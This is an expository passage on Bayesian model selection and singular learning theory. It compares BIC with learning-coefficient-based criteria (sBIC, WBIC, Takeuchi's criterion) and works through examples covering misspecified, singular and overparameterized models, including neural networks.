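At n = 1,000 the penalty is ½ log 1,000 − log log 1,000, which is 3.45 − 1.93, or about 1.5 nats. BIC's penalty for two parameters is 6.9 nats. Both figures leave out a constant, which is small in this example. Replacing the log-likelihood with its average and integrating directly gives about 1.4 nats. BIC therefore makes the evidence for this model look roughly two hundred times smaller than it is.

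Now suppose the data come from a unit with nonzero output, say a = b = ½. The Fisher matrix is invertible away from the two lines, so λ = 1 and m = 1, and the penalty is 6.9 nats, the same as BIC's. Unlike BIC's d/2, λ therefore depends on the data-generating distribution as well as on the model.

λ takes the value 1 however small the true unit is, as long as neither weight is zero. But as with BIC's Gaussian approximation, a weak unit needs a very large n before the formula applies. With a = b = 0.1, about 60,000 observations are necessary before predicting zero for every x loses even one nat in total. At smaller sample sizes, the evidence behaves much as it does for pure noise.

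The prior can also change λ, whereas in a regular model it affects only the constant term. If the prior density in the tanh example were proportional to ab, it would be zero on both lines, and each coordinate's ratio would rise from ½ to 1. Jeffreys' prior, whose density is proportional to √det I, is zero at every singular setting, and Watanabe notes that it always gives λ ≥ d/2. The small penalties of singular models therefore depend on a prior that puts some probability near the redundant settings.

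### Checking the rate by simulation

Drton and Plummer tested the theory on a mixture of two normal distributions, both with variance 1. Each observation comes from the distribution with mean μ₁ with probability α, and otherwise from the one with mean μ₂, so the model has three parameters. The prior was uniform for α and normal with standard deviation 4 for each mean. For each sample size from 50 to 100, in steps of ten, they generated 200 data sets and computed the evidence of each by averaging the likelihood over ten million draws from the prior.

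They then plotted twice the log of the ratio of the evidence to the likelihood under the true distribution, averaged over the data sets, against log n. The slope should be −2λ, and BIC predicts −3. When the data came from two components, with means −2 and 2 and α = 0.4, the fitted slope was −2.98. When the data came from a single standard normal distribution, it was −1.62. The theoretical slope there is −1.5, because λ is ¾, and the theoretical line lay within their 90 percent confidence bands. The sample sizes span only a factor of two, so the experiment tests the exact slope only roughly, but it clearly separates −1.5 from −3.

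The ¾ follows from the volume argument. A mixture whose means are both near zero differs from the standard normal in its overall mean, αμ₁ + (1 − α)μ₂, and in its variance. The divergence is roughly quadratic in both differences, so it stays below ε only if the overall mean is within about √ε of zero. The variance changes only with the squares of μ₁ and μ₂, so the individual means can be as large as ε^(1/4) if they nearly cancel, and α can take any value. The allowed region is √ε wide in one direction and ε^(1/4) wide in another, so its volume is ε^(3/4).

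Even after removing every flat direction, a parameter count can still be too high. Reduced-rank regression shows this. The model predicts several responses from several covariates through a matrix of limited rank, which is the same as a linear network with one narrow hidden layer. For five responses and three covariates, Drton and Plummer list the λ values that Aoyagi and Watanabe derived in 2005:

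| Rank the model allows | Half the number of weights | λ if true rank is 0 | λ if true rank is 1 | λ if true rank is 2 | λ if true rank is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 3.5 | – | – |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | – |
| 3 | 12 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

The last entry in each row is half the true dimension of the set of matrices, which careful users of BIC substitute for the number of weights. All the other entries are smaller. BIC therefore penalizes any model that allows a rank higher than the true one too much, and Drton and Plummer use this to explain why BIC picks ranks that are too small in simulation studies.

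### Choosing a model without knowing the truth

λ depends on the true distribution, which is unknown in practice. Choosing the rank of a regression matrix, for example, would require a penalty that depends on the true rank. Estimating the distribution and using its λ doesn't solve this, because λ can change abruptly when the distribution changes only slightly. In the tanh example, the estimate of a is almost never exactly zero, so this method would give λ = 1 even for pure noise.

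Drton and Plummer's answer is the singular Bayesian information criterion, or sBIC. Take a model and list every smaller candidate model inside it. For each smaller model, there is a typical λ and m that apply if the truth lies there, and these give one approximation to the evidence of the larger model:

(maximized likelihood) × (log n)^(m−1) / n^λ

sBIC averages these approximations, weighting each smaller model by its posterior probability. The posterior probabilities depend on the evidence, which is the quantity the criterion is meant to approximate. Drton and Plummer therefore put the approximations into the weights as well and solve the resulting equations. The smallest model gets its ordinary BIC score. Each larger model then requires solving one quadratic equation, and they prove that the system has exactly one positive solution.

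The resulting penalty is never larger than BIC's, and sBIC equals BIC for regular models. If the model contains the true distribution and some further conditions hold, the error is O(1), as it is for BIC in a regular model. In a simulation with 10 responses, 15 covariates and a true rank of 5, sBIC chose the correct rank in the great majority of 200 data sets at n = 300, while BIC chose 3 or 4 in nearly all of them. At n = 1,000, each criterion chose the wrong rank only twice.

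The main limit of sBIC is that someone has to work out λ first, though upper bounds can replace exact values. One easy bound is half the difference between the dimension of the model and the dimension of the set of equivalent parameter settings. With bounds of this kind, sBIC found the correct number of components in binomial mixtures at smaller sample sizes than BIC did. Robert and Rousseau object that needing λ removes BIC's appeal as an off-the-shelf formula. They also point out that sBIC is valid only on a bounded parameter space, and ask why a user who accepts Bayesian principles shouldn't just compute the evidence.

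Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) approximates the negative log evidence without needing λ. It averages the total loss, the negative log-likelihood of all n observations, over a tempered posterior, which is proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to a power β less than 1. Lowering β spreads the posterior over weights that fit less well. WBIC sets β = 1/log n.

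The average loss under the tempered posterior at β = 1/log n already contains the penalty because of the same volume law. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the total excess loss nK(w) averages about λ/β, which is λ log n at this β. There is also an exact version of this argument. The log evidence equals the average log-likelihood under the tempered posterior, integrated over β from 0 to 1. That average increases with β, so it equals the log evidence at exactly one β. Watanabe proved that this β multiplied by log n converges to 1.

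In an experiment on reduced-rank regression with six inputs, six outputs, a true rank of 3 and n = 500, WBIC chose rank 3 in all 100 data sets. Comparing the average loss at two values of β gives an estimate of λ. For the model that allowed rank 6, which has 72 weights, these estimates averaged 16.5, close to the theoretical value of 17 and far below d/2 = 36.

WBIC takes more computation than sBIC, because it requires sampling from the tempered posterior, and it is less accurate in theory. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) gives an error of O(1) for sBIC when λ is known and of order √log n for WBIC in singular models. The √log n error is random with mean zero, and it disappears in some models, including reduced-rank regression. If the model contains the true distribution, the standard deviation of this error is at most about √(λ log n / 2). With λ = 500 and n = 60,000,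 that bound is 52 nats, compared with a penalty of 5,500.

WBIC also tends to overestimate the evidence. *Discussion of: "A Bayesian information criterion for singular models"* (2016) reports this bias for normal mixtures and notes that WBIC can be sensitive to the prior. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Imai, 2019) traces the bias to a positive constant called the singular fluctuation, which depends on how much the log-likelihood of each observation varies under the tempered posterior. For a normal distribution with an unknown mean, the constant is ½.

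Imai computed WBIC's bias for two regressions on the strength of 42 samples of pine wood. The exact log evidence was −310.1 for one model and −301.7 for the other, and WBIC gave −308.1 and −299.3. Subtracting an estimate of the singular fluctuation changed the WBIC values to −310.1 and −300.8. Because WBIC overestimated both models by similar amounts, the difference between them was off by only 0.3 nats, too little to change which model was chosen. For a normal mixture fitted to standard normal data, the bias was about one nat at both n = 50 and n = 200. A bias of this size matters mainly when two models are nearly tied or differ greatly in complexity.

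One can also combine the two criteria by estimating λ on simulated data and using the estimate in sBIC. Imai did this in his paper on thresholds, using the variance of the log-likelihood under the tempered posterior. For the mixture with λ = ¾, his estimates averaged 0.84 at n = 50 and 0.76 at n = 1,000. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) proposes another criterion, on the grounds that WBIC has difficulty with large samples and estimates λ even when its value is already known from theory.

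### Averaging over weights and choosing one setting

λ also describes how well an average over weight settings predicts new data. The Bayes predictive distribution weights the predictions of every setting by its posterior probability. Its expected loss on the next observation equals the expected increase in the negative log evidence when that observation joins the data. The penalty grows by λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, which is about λ/n. Murfet and colleagues accordingly give λ/n as the leading term of the average divergence between the truth and the Bayesian prediction. For the tanh unit on pure noise, that is 0.0005 nats per observation at n = 1,000, half the error of a regular model with two parameters.

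But neural network training normally returns a single weight setting. The maximum-likelihood estimate has an average error of C/n. In a regular model, the constant C equals λ = d/2, so averaging over weight settings and picking the best fit give the same error at leading order. In a singular model, C is generally larger than λ.

The tanh unit shows why. If a can take either sign and b is fixed, the model has one free parameter, and fitting a to pure noise improves the log-likelihood by ½Z², where Z is approximately standard normal. The average improvement is ½, which already equals λ. But each b gives a differently shaped curve and a different Z, and least squares picks the b with the largest Z². This maximum is larger on average than any single Z², so C exceeds λ. All of the improvement comes from fitting noise, so it becomes error on new data. The Bayesian average avoids most of this error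 because it gives little weight to the few settings that happen to fit the noise best.

Hagiwara (2002), in *On the Problem in Model Selection of Neural Network Regression*, studied this effect for neural networks fitted to Gaussian noise by least squares. The expected errors depend on the maximum of a random process, as in the example. Hagiwara's bounds show that the networks have a lower expected training error and a higher expected generalization error than regular models, so they overfit more even though their λ is smaller. Hagiwara measured generalization only at the training inputs, and the result does not cover data with a real signal.

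The improvement from maximum likelihood can be smaller than d/2 in singular models, although Watanabe says it is much larger. The two-weight ReLU model with vw = 1 can only adjust the product of its weights, so the improvement averages ½, while d/2 is 1. Overfitting beyond d/2 requires a model that can fit many different shapes, such as a network with spare units that can each place a step anywhere in the input space.

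In experiments on small ReLU networks, Murfet and colleagues also sampled the posterior over the weights of the last one or two layers without a Gaussian approximation. Averaging over only these weights, at most 18 of them, predicted better than the single trained setting. A small λ therefore indicates that a Bayesian average would generalize well, but it does not guarantee that one set of trained weights will.

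### Networks with known learning coefficients

Calculating λ for a particular network is hard, and each architecture has needed its own analysis. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) lists exact results for mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines, Bayesian networks, factor analysis and some networks with one hidden layer. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi extended the result for reduced-rank regression to linear networks of any depth. Aoyagi has also obtained λ for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

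Even for deep linear networks, the learning coefficient is only partly known. Aoyagi's value is the smallest learning coefficient among all the parameter settings that match the truth, which is the one that governs the evidence. *From Global to Local* (2025) points out that the theorem doesn't identify which settings attain this minimum or give the coefficient at the others. If training reaches one of those other settings, the network's local learning coefficient may be larger.

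*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound on the local learning coefficient λ for networks with one hidden layer and an analytic activation function. ("Three-layer" counts the inputs and outputs as layers.) When the true function is zero and the network has no biases, the bound comes from adding up the powers in the activation function's Taylor series, smallest first. For tanh, these powers are 1, 3, 5 and so on. The bound on 2λ is the number of powers that can be added before the total exceeds the number of incoming weights, capped at the number of outgoing weights.

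With one input and one output, there is one item of each odd size. For a network with 100 tanh units, the sizes can add up to at most 100, and since 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100, ten items fit. The bound on λ is 5, while d/2 is 100. With a single unit, only the item of size 1 fits, which gives the λ = ½ of the noise example. For one input, Kurumadani's bound agrees with the exact values from earlier work.

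The powers appear because the output is a sum of terms in x, x³, x⁵ and so on, and each has to be nearly zero. If the incoming weights are small, the higher powers are negligible and only the first few terms restrict the outgoing weights. But keeping the incoming weights small also reduces the volume, so the largest volume comes from balancing these two effects.

With 784 inputs, 100 tanh units and ten outputs, the network has 79,400 weights, close to the digit network in earlier examples. If the true function is zero, the bound needs only 1,000 terms and 7,840 terms of order 1 are available, so λ is at most 500. At n = 60,000, the penalty is then at most about 5,500 nats, against 437,000 for BIC. The bound rises with the complexity of the true function. If that function needs ten of the hidden units, each of them contributes 397, half its number of weights, and the bound on λ becomes 4,420.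 If it needs all 100, the bound is d/2, as it should be for a network without redundant units. With two or more inputs, the true λ is sometimes smaller than Kurumadani's bound.

How λ grows with width depends strongly on the number of inputs. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) gives an upper bound on λ for wide networks that grows in proportion to H^(M/(M+1)), where H is the number of hidden units and M is the number of inputs. With one input, the bound grows as the square root of H, so 100 times as many units makes it 10 times as large. With 784 inputs, the exponent is about 0.999, so the bound grows almost as fast as the number of weights.

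Depth can even reduce λ. If a linear chain multiplies its input by the same weight w at each of L layers and the true function is zero, K is proportional to w^(2L). λ is then 1/(2L), which falls from ½ for one layer to 1/20 for ten. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues found similar decreases in networks with polynomial activation functions and repeated weights, using the first algorithm that computes λ exactly for any polynomial K in two parameters. Networks in practical use have far more than two parameters, so researchers have to estimate their λ by sampling. The exact values and bounds for networks also assume that some weight setting reproduces the true distribution perfectly.

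## The data do not come from the model

No setting of a network's weights exactly reproduces how people draw and label digits, and almost any model of real data has a similar limitation. Statisticians call a model misspecified when it does not contain the distribution that produced the data. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the influence of the prior fades as observations accumulate, while the effect of misspecification generally does not.

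If none of the candidate models is true, BIC cannot select the true model, but it can still approximate the log evidence. People often confuse selecting the true model with approximating the log evidence.

### What consistency means when every candidate is wrong

If some candidates contain the true distribution, BIC eventually rejects the ones that don't, because each of them loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood per observation and the penalty grows only as log n. When no candidate is true, Lv and Liu (2010), in *Model selection principles in misspecified models*, suggest calling a procedure consistent if it eventually selects the candidate closest to the truth, for instance in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a fixed list of regular models, BIC does this by the same argument if one of them is strictly closest.

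However, the closest candidate is often the largest one. Suppose that x is uniform between 0 and 1, and that y equals x plus normal noise of variance 1. Each candidate splits the interval into k equal parts and predicts a constant on each part. No step function equals the sloping line, so even the best fit with k steps loses 1/(24k²) nats per observation. BIC adds a penalty of (k/2) log n to the total loss of n/(24k²), and the k that minimizes the sum is about the cube root of n/(6 log n). That is 3 steps at n = 1,000, 23 at a million and 200 at a billion. The number of steps keeps growing with n, so it depends as much on n as on the line.

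### The evidence near the closest point

The quadratic approximation behind BIC requires a peak in the likelihood, which can exist even when the model is wrong. Let θ* be the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the truth. If θ* is unique, the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ converges to it. The second derivatives of the log-likelihood add up to about −nJ, where J is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss at θ*. If J is invertible, the Gaussian integral is the same as before with J in place of the Fisher matrix, so the (d/2) log n term remains and only the bounded terms change. Watanabe proves that λ = d/2 and m = 1, as in regular models, even for data that are not realizable, if θ* is unique, J is positive definite, and the prior and boundary meet the same conditions as before.

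The bounded terms can still matter. Lv and Liu derived an expansion of the log evidence for misspecified generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. One version of the resulting criterion penalizes the number of parameters and misspecification separately. *Large-Scale Model Selection with Misspecification* (2018) extends the expansion to high-dimensional problems.

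### Takeuchi's criterion

AIC has a different aim from BIC. It estimates how well the fitted model will predict new data, and it subtracts d from the maximized log-likelihood, with no log n. In 1976 Kei Takeuchi derived the version that allows for misspecification. Besides J, it uses the matrix K, the covariance of the gradient of one observation's loss at θ*. (This K is a matrix, unrelated to the divergence K(w) of singular learning theory.) The derivation has four steps:

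1. The expected loss has zero gradient at θ*. The training loss is an average over n observations, so its gradient g at θ* is random, with mean zero and covariance K/n.
2. The training loss has curvature of about J, so its minimum is at θ̂ ≈ θ* − J⁻¹g. The covariance of θ̂ is J⁻¹KJ⁻¹/n, which statisticians call the sandwich covariance.
3. Moving from θ* to θ̂ raises the expected loss by about ½ gᵀJ⁻¹g, which averages tr(J⁻¹K)/(2n). The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.
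4. The same move lowers the training loss by the same average amount.

On average, therefore,

expected loss of θ̂ ≈ training loss of θ̂ + tr(J⁻¹K)/n

Takeuchi's criterion subtracts tr(J⁻¹K) from the maximized log-likelihood, whereas AIC subtracts d. The two penalties are equal if the data come from the model at θ*. The probabilities of all outcomes sum to 1 for every θ, and differentiating that sum twice shows that J = K in this case. Both are then the Fisher matrix, so J⁻¹K is the identity and its trace is d.

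A normal model with variance fixed at 1 and an unknown mean has d = 1. If the data have variance σ² instead, then J = 1 and K = σ². With σ² = 4, this one parameter counts as four in Takeuchi's criterion, and with σ² = ¼ it counts as a quarter. BIC's penalty is ½ log n in both cases, which is the correct leading penalty term in the log evidence.

In this example BIC is right about the evidence, but the posterior has the wrong width. Its standard deviation is 1/√n for any σ, while the estimate actually varies by σ/√n. With σ² = 4, a 95 percent posterior interval contains the true mean only 67 percent of the time. Tempering the posterior with an exponent of ¼ would correct the width. Jewson notes that in general no single exponent corrects every parameter.

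Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, gives formulas that separate these two effects for Bayesian prediction. λ sets the penalty in the evidence. The singular fluctuation ν, which is the source of WBIC's bias, sets the gap between training error and prediction error, which is about 2ν/n. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and ν = ½ tr(J⁻¹K), so misspecification changes ν but not λ. When the model is also correct, ν equals d/2 too.

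### Tests on networks

The derivation requires a unique θ* and an invertible J, which deep networks generally lack. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that very wide networks satisfy these conditions. They use the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. In a wide enough network this matrix hardly changes during training, so the network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. For their proposition, they assume that the training loss has a unique minimizer and that the estimate is asymptotically normal.

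The uniqueness assumption is doubtful. A linear model with more weights than training outputs has a flat set of weight settings that fit equally well, and the starting point determines which one gradient descent reaches. The kernel can be invertible while the much larger matrix J, estimated from the same examples, is not. In practice, Naganuma and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity to J or use only its diagonal.

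They trained more than 5,000 networks, pairing 12 architectures with four image data sets in 15 combinations. Within each combination they varied settings such as the learning rate and momentum, then correlated an estimate of the trace with the gap between training and test loss. They used d/n as a rough indicator of closeness to the kernel regime and left out data augmentation and batch normalization.

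| Combinations | d/n | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Five small networks on shrunken MNIST images | 0.02 to 0.09 | −0.63 to 0.93 |
| Ten larger networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3,358 | 0.59 to 0.98 |

Three of the five small networks had negative correlations. The 0.93 correlation was for a linear network with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer.

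These correlations are for the ratio tr K / tr J, because computing the exact trace, tr(J⁻¹K), for even a small image network, ResNet-8, would need about 200 terabytes of memory. The ratio is a poor substitute for a parameter count because in a correct model J = K, so the ratio is 1 for any d. For the five small networks, the trace computed with full matrices still had rank correlations ranging from −0.62 to 0.89. Each correlation compares training runs of a single architecture, so d does not vary within it. The results support using the ratio to choose a learning rate, for example, but they do not test whether tr(J⁻¹K) can choose between networks of different sizes.

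### When Bayesian selection goes wrong

Bayesian inference settles on the closest distribution only under certain conditions. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a counterexample in ordinary linear regression. Each data point had 50 covariates, and candidate model p used the first p of them. The outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four covariates, plus noise.

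In the correct version of the experiment, the noise variance was 1/40 everywhere, as the models assume. In the other version, each point had a 50% chance of being "easy", with every covariate and the outcome exactly zero, and otherwise had noise of variance 1/20. The easy points lay exactly on the right regression function, the average noise variance was still 1/40, and the best model was still the one with four covariates.

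Bayesian model averaging did very well on the version of the data where the model was correct. On the other version, it put most of its weight on models with far too many covariates, predicted badly and was overconfident. It recovered only at very large n, and recovery took more data with 100 covariates than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen think it would never recover with unlimited covariates, though their experiments only suggest this. AIC, BIC and cross-validation also had severe problems with these data.

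The cause is that an average of distributions in the model need not belong to the model. Each linear model must use one noise variance for all points. Many different regression functions agree where every covariate is zero and disagree elsewhere, so the average of their distributions is narrow at the easy points and wide at the others, as the true distribution is. This average can assign the data a higher probability than any single distribution in the model, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression, and this increases the evidence. Lv and Liu show that, with equal prior probabilities, the model with the highest expected log evidence is the one whose averaged distribution is closest to the truth, whether or not any candidate is correct. Bayesian inference therefore compresses the data well here, but it does not predict the outcome with a small squared error, which is what most users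 of regression want.

The remedy is to temper the likelihood by raising it to a power η below 1, chosen using the data. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes tries values of η from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order, forms the tempered posterior from the earlier points, and records the loss on the next point, averaged over parameter values drawn from that posterior. It then selects the η with the smallest total loss. Because SafeBayes averages the losses instead of the predictions, a mixture's score does not improve when the mixture predicts better than its members. In a polynomial version of the experiment with 100 points, SafeBayes selected an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. When the models were correct, it was nearly as good as standard Bayes, and sometimes better.

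Choosing η by maximizing the evidence did not work, because the evidence was the source of the problem. Grünwald and Roos report that MDL without modification can also perform poorly under misspecification. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they chose their data to cause problems. The effect shrank when the easy points were close to zero rather than exactly zero, and they leave open how often it occurs in real data.

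### Singular models with the truth outside

Networks are usually both singular and misspecified. Watanabe's formula with λ log n then needs another condition, called relatively finite variance, which the proof behind WBIC also assumes. Let f(x, w) be the log-likelihood lost on observation x by using weights w instead of the closest setting w₀. The average of f must be at least some fixed positive multiple of the average of f² for all w near the optimum. This holds if some setting of the weights gives the true distribution, or if the closest setting is unique and J is positive definite. Otherwise it can fail.

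The condition keeps random variation from overwhelming the real differences between weight settings. Over n observations, the real difference is n times the average of f, while the random variation is about the square root of n times the average of f². Suppose each observation is a point in the plane, and the model says that points scatter normally, with variance 1 in each direction, around some point (w, w²) on a parabola. If the true center is (0, ½), the closest setting is w = 0. The average of f is then ½w⁴, but the average of f² is about w². At w = 0.1 the average of f² is about 200 times the average of f, and the ratio grows without limit as w approaches zero. For large n, the log marginal likelihood is about ⅓ log n below the maximized log-likelihood. BIC's penalty is ½ log n, and the volume argument for λ gives ¼ log n. The model is regular, with an invertible Fisher matrix everywhere,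 so both penalties are wrong here only because of where the true center is.

The condition also fails when two different distributions in the model are equally close to the truth. *From Global to Local* lists the absence of such ties as a separate part of the condition. In Grünwald and van Ommen's example, the data are tosses of a fair coin, but the model contains only two coins, whose probabilities of heads are 0.2 and 0.8. After 10,000 tosses the two log-likelihoods differ by 110 nats on average, so the posterior puts nearly all its probability on one coin, although both are equally wrong.

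*Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) shows that such ties add a term proportional to √n to the expected log evidence. Its example is a single sigmoid unit fitted to a function that rises, stays flat and then falls. The unit can follow the rise or the fall but not both, so two mirror-image settings are equally good. The maximized log-likelihood contains the same √n gain, so a criterion that starts from it already includes this term. But which region dominates depends on chance, and the λ that applies is the one for that region.

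When the regions differ in loss, the preferred one can change with n. Watanabe's 2024 review shows that the posterior favors the region with the smallest n × loss + λ log n. Suppose one region of weight space has λ = 5 and another has λ = 15 but a loss lower by 0.001 nats per observation. The posterior favors the simpler region until n reaches about 117,000, then switches to the other. This is the same effect as in the step-function example, but within a single network.

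### What n counts

BIC's log n assumes that the second derivatives of the log-likelihood grow in proportion to n, as they do for independent observations from one distribution. With other kinds of data, the penalty depends on how fast these derivatives grow.

Image classifiers often train on augmented data, which includes shifted, rotated or recolored copies of each image. If each of the 60,000 digits has nine such copies and every image counts as an observation, the BIC penalty for a million weights rises only from 5.5 to 6.7 million nats, but the number of nats needed to code the labels by guessing grows tenfold, to 1.38 million. The largest network that could beat guessing then grows from 25,000 weights to 208,000, although nobody has labelled a new image.

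A receiver who knows how the copies were made needs only the original 60,000 labels, so n is 60,000. One consistent way to use the copies is to average the log-probability of the label over the ten versions of each image, which is the same as raising each version's likelihood to the power 1/10. The resulting label probabilities sum to at most 1, so they still define a code. Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment shows the same effect with exact duplicates. Half of the points were identical and carried little information, and SafeBayes needed about twice as many points to reach the same accuracy as when the model was correct.

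Text raises a different problem, because its tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, depend on one another. The log-likelihood is still a sum over tokens, since the model predicts each token from the earlier ones, and a sender still has to transmit every token. But dependence changes how much information each token gives about the parameters. For example, in a long normal series where each value has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, N values determine the mean only as well as N/19 independent values would, so the penalty is ½ log N − 1.5 nats. The 1.5 does not grow with N, but a similar correction to each of a million parameters would add up to 1.5 million nats. If the model wrongly treats the values as independent, K has to include the covariances between them, and this single mean counts as 19 parameters in Takeuchi's criterion.

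The distribution of the data can also change over time, as when a learning agent's actions affect what it observes. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends Watanabe's formula to observations that are not identically distributed, under its own version of the relatively finite variance condition.

The value of n can differ between parameters of the same model. If a billion tokens come from a million documents, a parameter that affects every token could have a penalty of ½ log 10⁹, or 10.4 nats. A parameter that describes only how documents differ in topic gets information from at most a million cases, so its penalty is at most ½ log 10⁶, or about 6.9 nats.

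## More parameters than observations

BIC's derivation holds d fixed and lets n grow, so the data eventually determine every parameter far more precisely than the prior does. But engineers usually enlarge a network when they get more data. If d doubles whenever n doubles, the number of observations per parameter stays the same, so the network never approaches the limit that the derivation assumes.

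Linear regression shows what the evidence does instead, because with normal noise and a normal prior it has an exact formula.

### The exact penalty in linear regression

Suppose that n outcomes equal Xθ plus normal noise of variance 1, where X is the n × d matrix of inputs, and that the prior makes the d weights independent standard normals. The outcomes are then jointly normal, and

log p(data) = log p(data | θ̃) − ½‖θ̃‖² − ½ Σ log(1 + n·sᵢ)

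Here θ̃ is the weight setting that maximizes likelihood times prior, and the sᵢ are the eigenvalues of the input covariance matrix XᵀX/n, which is also the Fisher matrix of this model. Each eigenvalue measures how much the inputs vary along one direction in weight space. The first two terms measure the fit, and the last is the penalty.

The data provide n·sᵢ units of information about direction i, and the prior provides 1. A direction adds about ½ log n plus a constant to the penalty when n·sᵢ is large, and almost nothing when it is small. If d is fixed and every sᵢ is positive, every n·sᵢ is large once n is large enough, and the penalty becomes (d/2) log n plus a constant.

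If n = 10,000 and there are 1,000 directions, 10 with s = 1 and 990 with s = 10⁻⁶, then the product ns is 10,000 for each strong direction and 0.01 for each weak one.

| Formula | 10 strong directions | 990 weak directions | Total penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: ½ Σ log(1 + n·sᵢ) | 46 | 5 | 51 |
| BIC: (d/2) log n | 46 | 4,559 | 4,605 |
| Laplace with the determinant: ½ Σ log(n·sᵢ) | 46 | −2,280 | −2,234 |

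The last row uses the Gaussian approximation from BIC's derivation (Laplace's method) but keeps the determinant that BIC drops, which turns the penalty into a large bonus. In a weak direction, the likelihood has a width of 10 and the prior a width of 1. The approximation treats the prior as constant across the whole likelihood peak, so it counts far more prior probability than exists. The full formula also includes ½‖θ̂‖², evaluated at the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂. In the weak directions θ̂ is mostly noise, and this term averages about 50,000 nats, so the full formula is wrong by even more in the opposite direction.

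The first two rows are not quite comparable, because BIC starts from the maximized likelihood and the exact formula starts from the fit at θ̃. For data from the model itself, the log evidence is on average 551 nats below the maximized log-likelihood, which is the 51 nats plus ½ nat for each direction. The BIC estimate of this gap is 4,605 nats.

Singularity does not cause this failure. The Fisher matrix is invertible, and the model is identifiable and contains the truth, so λ = d/2 and Watanabe's λ log n is also 4,605 nats. Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* that the criteria for singular models also rely on the large-data limit. Even at n = 100 million, the example is far from that limit, with an exact penalty of 2,377 nats against BIC's 9,210.

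If d is larger than n, at most n eigenvalues are non-zero, because X has only n rows. Parameters beyond the n-th cannot add a term to the penalty, but they can slowly enlarge the existing terms by making the input vectors longer. If the squared length of every input vector is at most B, the penalty is at most (n/2) log(1 + B) for any d.

For example, with 1,000 observations of a million independent covariates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the penalty is about 500 × log 1,000,000, or 6,900 nats. BIC swaps the number of parameters and the number of observations in the formula, which gives 500,000 × log 1,000, or 3.5 million nats. If the prior variance of each weight is 1/d instead of 1, the penalty is only about 350 nats, and adding more covariates of the same kind does not raise it.

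### The effective number of parameters

The penalty's rate of growth gives another way to count parameters. Holding the eigenvalues fixed and differentiating with respect to log n gives

½ Σ n·sᵢ / (1 + n·sᵢ) = γ/2

The sum γ is the effective number of parameters, which David MacKay used in his work on Bayesian neural networks in the early 1990s. Each direction contributes a number between 0 and 1. In a direction with n·sᵢ = 0.01, the estimate θ̃ is about 1 percent of the maximum-likelihood estimate, so the prior determines nearly all of it and the direction counts as about 0.01 of a parameter. In the example, the strong directions contribute 10.0 in total and the weak ones 9.8, so γ is 19.8, while BIC counts 1,000 parameters.

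γ depends on n. With the same eigenvalues it is 10 at n = 100, 505 at a million and 990 at 100 million. In a regular model γ/2 tends to λ = d/2, but at any realistic n it can be far smaller. Rao also recommends using the slope of the log evidence to diagnose effective dimension.

However, replacing d with γ in BIC does not give the right penalty. In the example, (γ/2) log n is 91 nats, while the exact value is 51. Multiplying by log n ignores the fact that the slope was lower at smaller n, when the weak directions contributed almost nothing.

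Real inputs rarely split so neatly into strong and weak directions. If the eigenvalues instead fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, then at n = 10,000 the penalty is 149 nats for a model with 1,000 directions and 153 nats for one with 10,000. If n and d both grow to a million, the penalty rises to about 1,570 nats, while BIC's penalty for the same model is 6.9 million nats. The penalty grows roughly as the square root of n, so no fixed coefficient times log n can describe it.

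### Choosing a model when d grows with n

Consistency also depends on keeping d fixed. In 1979 Mervyn Stone gave a counterexample with many small groups of observations. In one model all groups have the same mean, and in the other each group has its own. *A Bayes factor with reasonable model selection consistency for ANOVA model* (Maruyama, 2009) restates Stone's result for the case where the noise variance is known. If the number of groups grows while the number of observations per group stays bounded, BIC selects the common-mean model with probability tending to one, even when the means differ.

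In a simple version, each group has five observations, the noise variance is 1, and the true group means vary around zero with variance 1. The simpler model sets every mean to zero. Fitting a group's mean improves the log-likelihood by 3 nats on average. BIC penalizes each mean by ½ log n, where n is the number of observations in all the groups, so the penalty exceeds the improvement once there are more than 80 groups. With 1,000 groups, BIC favors the false model by about 1,260 nats. The exact evidence, with a standard normal prior on each mean, favors the true model by about 1,600 nats. Its penalty is only ½ log 6, or 0.9 nats, per group, because only five observations carry information about each mean.

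Berger, Ghosh and Mukhopadhyay (2003), in *Approximations and consistency of Bayes factors as model dimension grows*, attribute Stone's counterexample to BIC's poor approximation of the evidence in this setting. They derive approximations that remain valid there. According to Maruyama, one of these, GBIC, selects the right model in Stone's setting.

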